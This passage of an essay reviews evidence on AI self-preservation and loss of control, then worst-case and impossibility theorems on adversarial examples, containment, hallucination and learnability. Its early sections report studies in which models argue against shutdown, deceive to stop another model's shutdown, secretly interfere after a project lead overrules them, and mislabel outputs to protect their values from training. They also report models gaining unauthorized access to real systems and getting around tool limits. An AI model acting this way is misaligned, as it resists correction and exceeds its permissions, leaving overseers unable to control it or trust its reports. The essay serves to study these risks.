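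Training can also make models more inclined to argue against being shut down. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single answers that treat an AI's continued operation as worth preserving. The models were then tested on 36 scenarios involving shutdown, replacement or deactivation, and they argued against shutdown in longer conversations. One conversation scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, although the model only argued and did not refuse or deceive anyone. Since modest amounts of text can make models either more or less inclined to resist shutdown, the choice of training data may matter far more than how many possible goals favour survival.

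### Newer models and other motives

In 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other AI systems. OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and others used deception to prevent another model's shutdown without being told to. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would lead to a shutdown, according to Fortune (2026).

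The theorems are about an agent's own options, so they would explain this only if the other model's survival helped the agent reach some goal. Imitation of human writing, which often depicts loyalty to partners, is a plausible alternative explanation, but the reported results don't establish it.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up the blackmail study with 14 newer models. In one scenario, run on 12 of the models, a project lead had overruled an AI research agent's ethical objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and did so secretly in 11. The other 11 models each interfered in 2 to 13 runs, and told the team in all but one case.

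These rates are rough, since two cases out of 20 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 30%. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios in which models would fail, and refined this one mainly against two of the models. The results are therefore closer to a worst case than to an average, and a low rate may only mean that the search missed a model's weak point.

Their other main experiment isolates one cause much better. Models had to label whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had always refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The experimenters changed only the stated consequence of the label.

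| Judge | Correct label would discourage refusals in future models | Wrong label would discourage them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% mislabelled | 16.7% mislabelled |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% mislabelled | 3.3% mislabelled |

The judges evidently chose labels partly for their effect on later training, which is a fairly pure case of instrumental reasoning. Omohundro and Bostrom expected almost any agent to try to protect its values from change. But the experiment involves particular values that Claude models often treat as important, namely opposition to mass surveillance and to distressing AI systems. It shows a model acting to protect values it already has, and doesn't show that most possible values would lead to the same behaviour.

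An explicit option to decline made wrong labels much rarer, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave them in 26.7% of calls when the correct label would have discouraged refusals. Several judge models from other developers mislabelled only 1% to 14% of cases without that option. The comparison is not quite fair because the experimenters selected cases that Claude models care about.

### Unintended actions on real websites

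Some evidence comes from outside simulated companies. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). In a later assessment, Anthropic called the actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models never abandoned the exercises for another goal, never tried to hide evidence, and in some cases tried to end the task.

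Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes less severe cases. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website (in one case, an invented tip to the Philadelphia police), reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. In most cases it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

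Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report omits the number of incidents and the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how common the behaviour is. The review is still under way, and Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools work reliably.

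These models met an obstacle to an assigned task and got past it. No one was threatening to shut them down, and none of the four categories involves a model gathering access for later use. Either a habit of finishing tasks or narrow instrumental reasoning would explain their behavior. Unclear limits may also have contributed, since a request to find information doesn't list everything the model must not do to get it. Telling these causes apart would require controlled comparisons like those in the shutdown experiments.

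*Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents* (Syzov, 2026, in Ukrainian) reports that Anthropic itself points to its alignment training, which it acknowledges is not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. This resembles the gap that Kutasov and colleagues found behind the blackmail, where safety training had covered chats but not tool use.

### How good the evidence is

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They asked whether each test measured the intended property, covered its full scope, and carried over to real use. They rated self-preservation and goal misgeneralization "weakly plausible", meaning there is supporting evidence with serious limitations. The rating is not an estimate of probability.

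No study scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, so their sample probably contains too many striking positive results, yet the evidence still earned only this rating. They don't treat weak evidence as reassurance, because realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviours may be impossible to run responsibly. The evidence would then stay weak even if a model were capable of those behaviours.

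## When a worst-case theorem is the right tool

A worst-case theorem, or at least a determined search for the worst case, is needed when somebody will be looking for situations in which a system fails, when a single failure would be a disaster, or when a developer promises that failures are impossible. A measured failure rate isn't enough in these cases because it covers only the situations that the testers tried.

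### Adversarial examples

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and co-authors found that changes too small for people to see could make an image classifier give the wrong label. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. In a well-known case from 2014, a network recognized a photograph of a panda but labelled it a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after a tiny change to the pixels.

Average performance hides this problem because random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out, while an attacker who knows a classifier's weights can make every change push the score the same way. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images, the attacker can move the score about 55 times as far as random changes do, the same factor as for the adversary in Miller and colleagues' model of changes in the data. A classifier can therefore be almost unaffected by random noise and still fail whenever someone attacks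 it.

The main defence is adversarial training, which *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Madry and co-authors with formalizing as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}(w;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

For each training image $x$ with label $y$, training searches for the permitted change $\delta$ that increases the loss most, then adjusts the weights $w$ to reduce the loss on the changed image. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 8. The formula averages over images but takes the worst case over changes, because the attacker controls only the changes.

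Testing a defence also requires a search for attacks, and a weak search makes the defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack and used it to retest more than 50 defended models. According to *Auto-ART*, most of them were over 10 percentage points less accurate under attack than their developers had reported.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects AutoAttack results for 186 defended models published up to 2024. The last column below shows how much less accurate these models were, on average, on unaltered images than undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

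| Images and largest change | Models | Mean accuracy, unaltered | Mean accuracy, attacked | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model scored 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.3% under attack, while the best undefended model scored 99.5% on unaltered images. If the undefended model gets every attacked image wrong, as ordinary networks nearly do, the robust model has higher average accuracy only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. Attackers rarely alter holiday photographs, so the undefended model is the better choice for sorting them.

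But an average may be the wrong measure for someone who faces attackers. If an attacker can try 20 unrelated images and needs only one to succeed, the attack has about a 99.7% chance of working against even the most robust model.

AutoAttack can't provide a guarantee, because a stronger attack might find failures that it missed. That takes a theorem. If a network's outputs can change at most $K$ times as fast as its input, then no change of length less than

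$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,K}$$

can alter its decision on an image. One can use the product of the layers' spectral norms as $K$. For ordinary networks, this product is usually so large that the guarantee covers almost nothing, but developers can train networks to keep it small. The guarantee then holds against every attacker who stays within the limit, including ones who use methods nobody has thought of. It gives no protection against someone who rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object.

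### Worst-case thinking in alignment research

Some alignment researchers apply a similar standard to training methods. In 2021, Paul Christiano described looking for any plausible story about how a proposed method could produce a badly misaligned system. If he finds one, he revises the method or drops it, even if the story is unlikely to come true. Researchers can do this on paper, long before anyone builds the systems.

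Buck Shlegeris's post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates several reasons for such pessimism that people often confuse. One is that an AI system may itself be searching for the bad case. If ten clever people review the proposals of a powerful misaligned system, the system will probably come up with something harmful that they miss. It can do this even if harmful plans are rare. Suppose one plan in a million would be disastrous and get past the reviewers. A randomly chosen plan would almost certainly not be one of them, but a system that considered ten million plans would almost certainly find one.

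Shlegeris argues that SGD is different because it doesn't optimize for harm. The risk depends on what share of the models SGD might find are dangerous and would pass through training undetected, not on whether any such model exists. If half of the models SGD might find were aligned, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving. We can therefore use a worst-case argument to work out what to expect from a capable system that is already misaligned, but we need an average-case argument to predict whether training will produce one.

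Quintin Pope, who wrote the counting arguments essay with Belrose, has raised a related objection to treating alignment as a branch of computer security. Security experts assume the worst because clever attackers look for every flaw in a system, while most other fields, including ordinary machine learning, don't have such attackers. This is a good objection to worst-case assumptions about training, but a weaker one to worst-case assumptions about a finished system that might itself become the attacker.

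Several of Shlegeris's other reasons are about which problems to work on and don't imply that the worst case is likely. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. This is usually false, but they assume it because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. A commenter on the post adds that worst cases are often much simpler to reason about than realistic ones.

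Another reason depends on where extra effort makes the most difference. Suppose the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research progresses. A little more progress then raises the chance in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its current value. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 50%, but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 1% or 99%. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should therefore work on scenarios worse than they expect, and someone who thinks it is likely should work on better ones.

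Many small risks can also add up. Shlegeris doesn't think it very likely that terrorists will infiltrate the team that labels an AI system's training data, but guesses that there are about a hundred scenarios as plausible as that one. If each independently had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 63%. This calculation supports a pessimistic forecast, but it requires estimates of the individual probabilities, which a worst-case argument doesn't supply.

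### A checker for every program

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) uses a worst-case theorem to argue that nobody can reliably contain a superintelligent machine. The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program $T$ and every input $I$, whether $T$ eventually stops when run on $I$.

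Suppose we had a checker that could always tell whether a given program would harm people. For any program $T$ and input $I$, we could write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program would do harm exactly when $T$ stops on $I$, so we could use the checker to find out whether $T$ stops. Since this works for every $T$ and $I$, the checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such checker can exist.

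The proof rules out a checker that always finishes and is always right, whatever program we give it. A cautious checker can still approve some safe programs and reject everything it can't verify, and people can still write programs in a form that makes them easy to check.

Alfonseca and colleagues consider this second option, which computer scientists call formal verification, and reject it. They argue that a machine able to solve humanity's hardest problems must be able to run any program and must take the state of the world as its input, while formal verification works only for highly restricted programs. But being able to run any program doesn't make everything about a machine undecidable. Suppose an outer program runs whatever code we give it, stops it after an hour, and prints a single number, adjusted if necessary to lie between 0 and 1. We can prove that the number will be between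 0 and 1 even if we can't predict it.

The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use as an illustration, shows how much people can learn about individual programs without a general method. It asks how long a Turing machine (an idealized computer) with a given number of states can run before it stops. No algorithm can answer this for every number of states. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues pointed out that nobody knew whether about 40 of the five-state machines would ever stop. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) settled one of the two hardest remaining cases. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (bbchallenge Collaboration, 2025) completed the work with a computer-checked proof that covers all of the roughly 17 trillion five-state machines and gives the answer as 47,176,870 steps. The collaboration calls some larger machines "Cryptids" because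 predicting them would require solving very hard problems in mathematics.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept the impossibility result for arbitrary AI systems. In their version of the proof, a model runs the checker on its own code and misbehaves if the checker approves it. But they say developers don't have to start with an arbitrary system. In the published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), they argue that alignment should be a guaranteed property of the architecture.

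An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. If its inputs are $L$ bits long, we could in principle test all $2^L$ of them. For CIFAR-10 images that is about $10^{7{,}398}$ inputs, so the problem is decidable but infeasible in practice. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest adding a judge, a program that inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The combined system meets the judge's criteria by construction. If the network runs in a loop, as AI agents do, a counter can force it to stop after a set number of steps.

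This answers the undecidability argument but leaves most of the alignment problem unsolved. Somebody still has to write a judge that recognizes harm, which Melo and colleagues acknowledge is the main practical difficulty. They also stress that making alignment decidable doesn't make a system aligned.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a general AI would rewrite itself, so a certificate for its current version isn't enough. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that one can check a single finite system, at least in principle, but proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite. The paper concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving.

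The new theorem also covers every possible way a system could rewrite itself, but developers could restrict which rewrites they allow. For example, they could require each new version to come with a safety proof that a simple program can check. Gumbau Mezquita considers this option but thinks it sacrifices generality. The disagreement is then about how much capability developers would lose with such limits, which the theorem doesn't measure.

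*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue for an even broader conclusion, that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. The theorems imply that no method can predict everything such a model might do, but not that any particular behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, is unpredictable or likely.

### Proofs that language models must hallucinate

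A language model hallucinates when it states something plausible but false. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower limit on how often this happens with arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. The theorem assumes that the model is calibrated, which means roughly that statements it gives a certain probability appear about that often in real text.

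Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once. By a statistical rule that goes back to Turing, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new to the model. A calibrated model therefore has to assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. But 364 of the 365 possible birthdays for each person are wrong, so nearly all of this probability goes to false statements.

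Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With probability at least 99%, the error rate is at least

$$s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $s$ is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures the model's miscalibration. For birthdays, with $s = 0.2$, a billion examples and no miscalibration, the limit is about 19%.

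This worst-case theorem is useful because it holds for every training algorithm and its conditions roughly describe pretraining, which rewards calibration. But Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. According to the 2025 paper, it is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining. A program with a small database and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and respond "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text.

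Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because tests reward guessing. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". They suggest stating the penalty for errors in advance. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and "I don't know" scores 0, a model should answer only if it is more than 90% confident.

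Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a much broader claim with a different kind of proof. They list all the models in some large class and all possible questions. Then they define an imaginary "truth" in which the correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

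Xu and colleagues' proof is correct, and no amount of training data can get around it. But it chooses the correct answers specifically to contradict the models, whereas the capital of France doesn't depend on any model's output. They conclude that real language models must hallucinate because the formal world in the proof is part of the real one. This would follow if a language model had to be right about every computable function, but nobody expects that.

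The theorem also counts errors without weighting them by how often they come up. Suppose a model answers every question of up to 2,000 characters correctly and every longer question wrongly. It fails on infinitely many questions, but if only one question in a million is longer than 2,000 characters, its error rate is one in a million. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that the probability of hallucination can be made as small as one likes, even for a truth like the one Xu and colleagues construct. This requires enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be.

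Their theorem isn't a forecast either. It assumes nothing about the structure of language, so in the worst case the training data would have to include nearly every question people are likely to ask.

Measured results have improved a great deal. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions. A model's score is essentially its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower the score. The best score at launch was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a top score of 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and scored 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of them incorrectly.

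None of this contradicts the theorems. The result about calibrated base models doesn't directly apply to these models, because they have had further training after pretraining and can decline to answer. The theorem of Xu and colleagues is compatible with any score. The models still often make errors on difficult questions, but the theorems didn't imply that their scores would stay near zero.

### A proof that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

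People have also used worst-case theorems to argue that AI will achieve less than its developers hope. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and co-authors say they have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. Like the proof that training a three-node network is NP-complete, their proof shows that a fast method for creating such systems would also solve a problem experts believe has no fast solution.

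In the theorem, an engineer can sample as many pairs of situations and human behaviours as she likes, and she has to find a program of limited size that picks suitable behaviour somewhat more often than chance. The proof connects her task to a problem in which we receive samples with yes-or-no labels and a promise that either some short, fast program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. If a fast learning method worked on all data, we could run it on the samples and test whether the resulting program beat chance on new ones, which would tell us which case we were in. Telling the two cases apart is known to be intractable, so no fast method works on all data.

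*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that this argument starts with records of human behaviour, but its proof needs a learner that works on any data an efficient program can generate. Such data could include the output of a cryptographic scrambling function, which no one expects a learner to predict. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For instance, people's chess moves mostly follow the rules of chess.

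The proof uses nothing specific to human behaviour, so it would reach the same conclusion if "human-like intelligence" were replaced with "recognizing the objects in ImageNet". Yet networks have classified ImageNet photographs well since 2012. The argument would even apply to telling light images from dark ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because it belongs to a family that contains both hard and easy puzzles.

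A defender could reply that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including cryptographic ones, so human behaviour contains patterns that no learner could find. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that learning these patterns may become much easier if the training data include the intermediate steps. Such cases also may not matter, because a system that couldn't guess the output of a secret code could still be as intelligent as a person, who can't guess it either.

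Guerzhoy claims only that the theorem doesn't rule out achieving human-like AI by learning. Proving that this is intractable would require a mathematical description of human behaviour and an argument that covers learners whose inductive biases suit that behaviour.

### Matching the theorem to the claim

In all three kinds of impossibility proof, the mathematician can choose the hardest instance: a program that defeats the checker, a truth that contradicts the models, or data that no learner can handle. (Kalai and Vempala's theorem is different, because it describes typical facts of one kind.) This is appropriate when someone in the real world can also choose the hardest instance, as an attacker can with adversarial examples. But people wanted to support claims about particular systems, ordinary facts and human behaviour, which nobody had chosen to be as hard as possible.

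A reader can avoid this mistake by checking whether "for every" and "there exists" range over the same things in the theorem as in the claim. The order of the two phrases also matters. If no single key opens every lock, then for every key there exists a lock that it doesn't open. It doesn't follow that there exists a lock that no key can open, or that the lock on your front door is one.

| Claim | What a theorem would have to prove |
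|---|---|
| This system is safe against any attacker with these powers | Every attack within those powers fails on this system |
| No method works on every system | For every method, there exists a system on which it fails |
| Nobody can verify this system | Every method fails on this particular system |
| This training method will probably produce a safe system | Safe systems are common among those that this method tends to produce |

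The undecidability theorem supports the second claim, though people often cite it for the third. If a regulator promised a correct verdict on every submitted program, the theorem would show that it could not keep the promise, and a hostile developer could submit a program written to defeat its checker. If the regulator promised to approve only programs that came with a valid safety proof, the theorem would be no obstacle. The difficulty would then be defining safety well enough to prove it and building useful systems that meet the definition.
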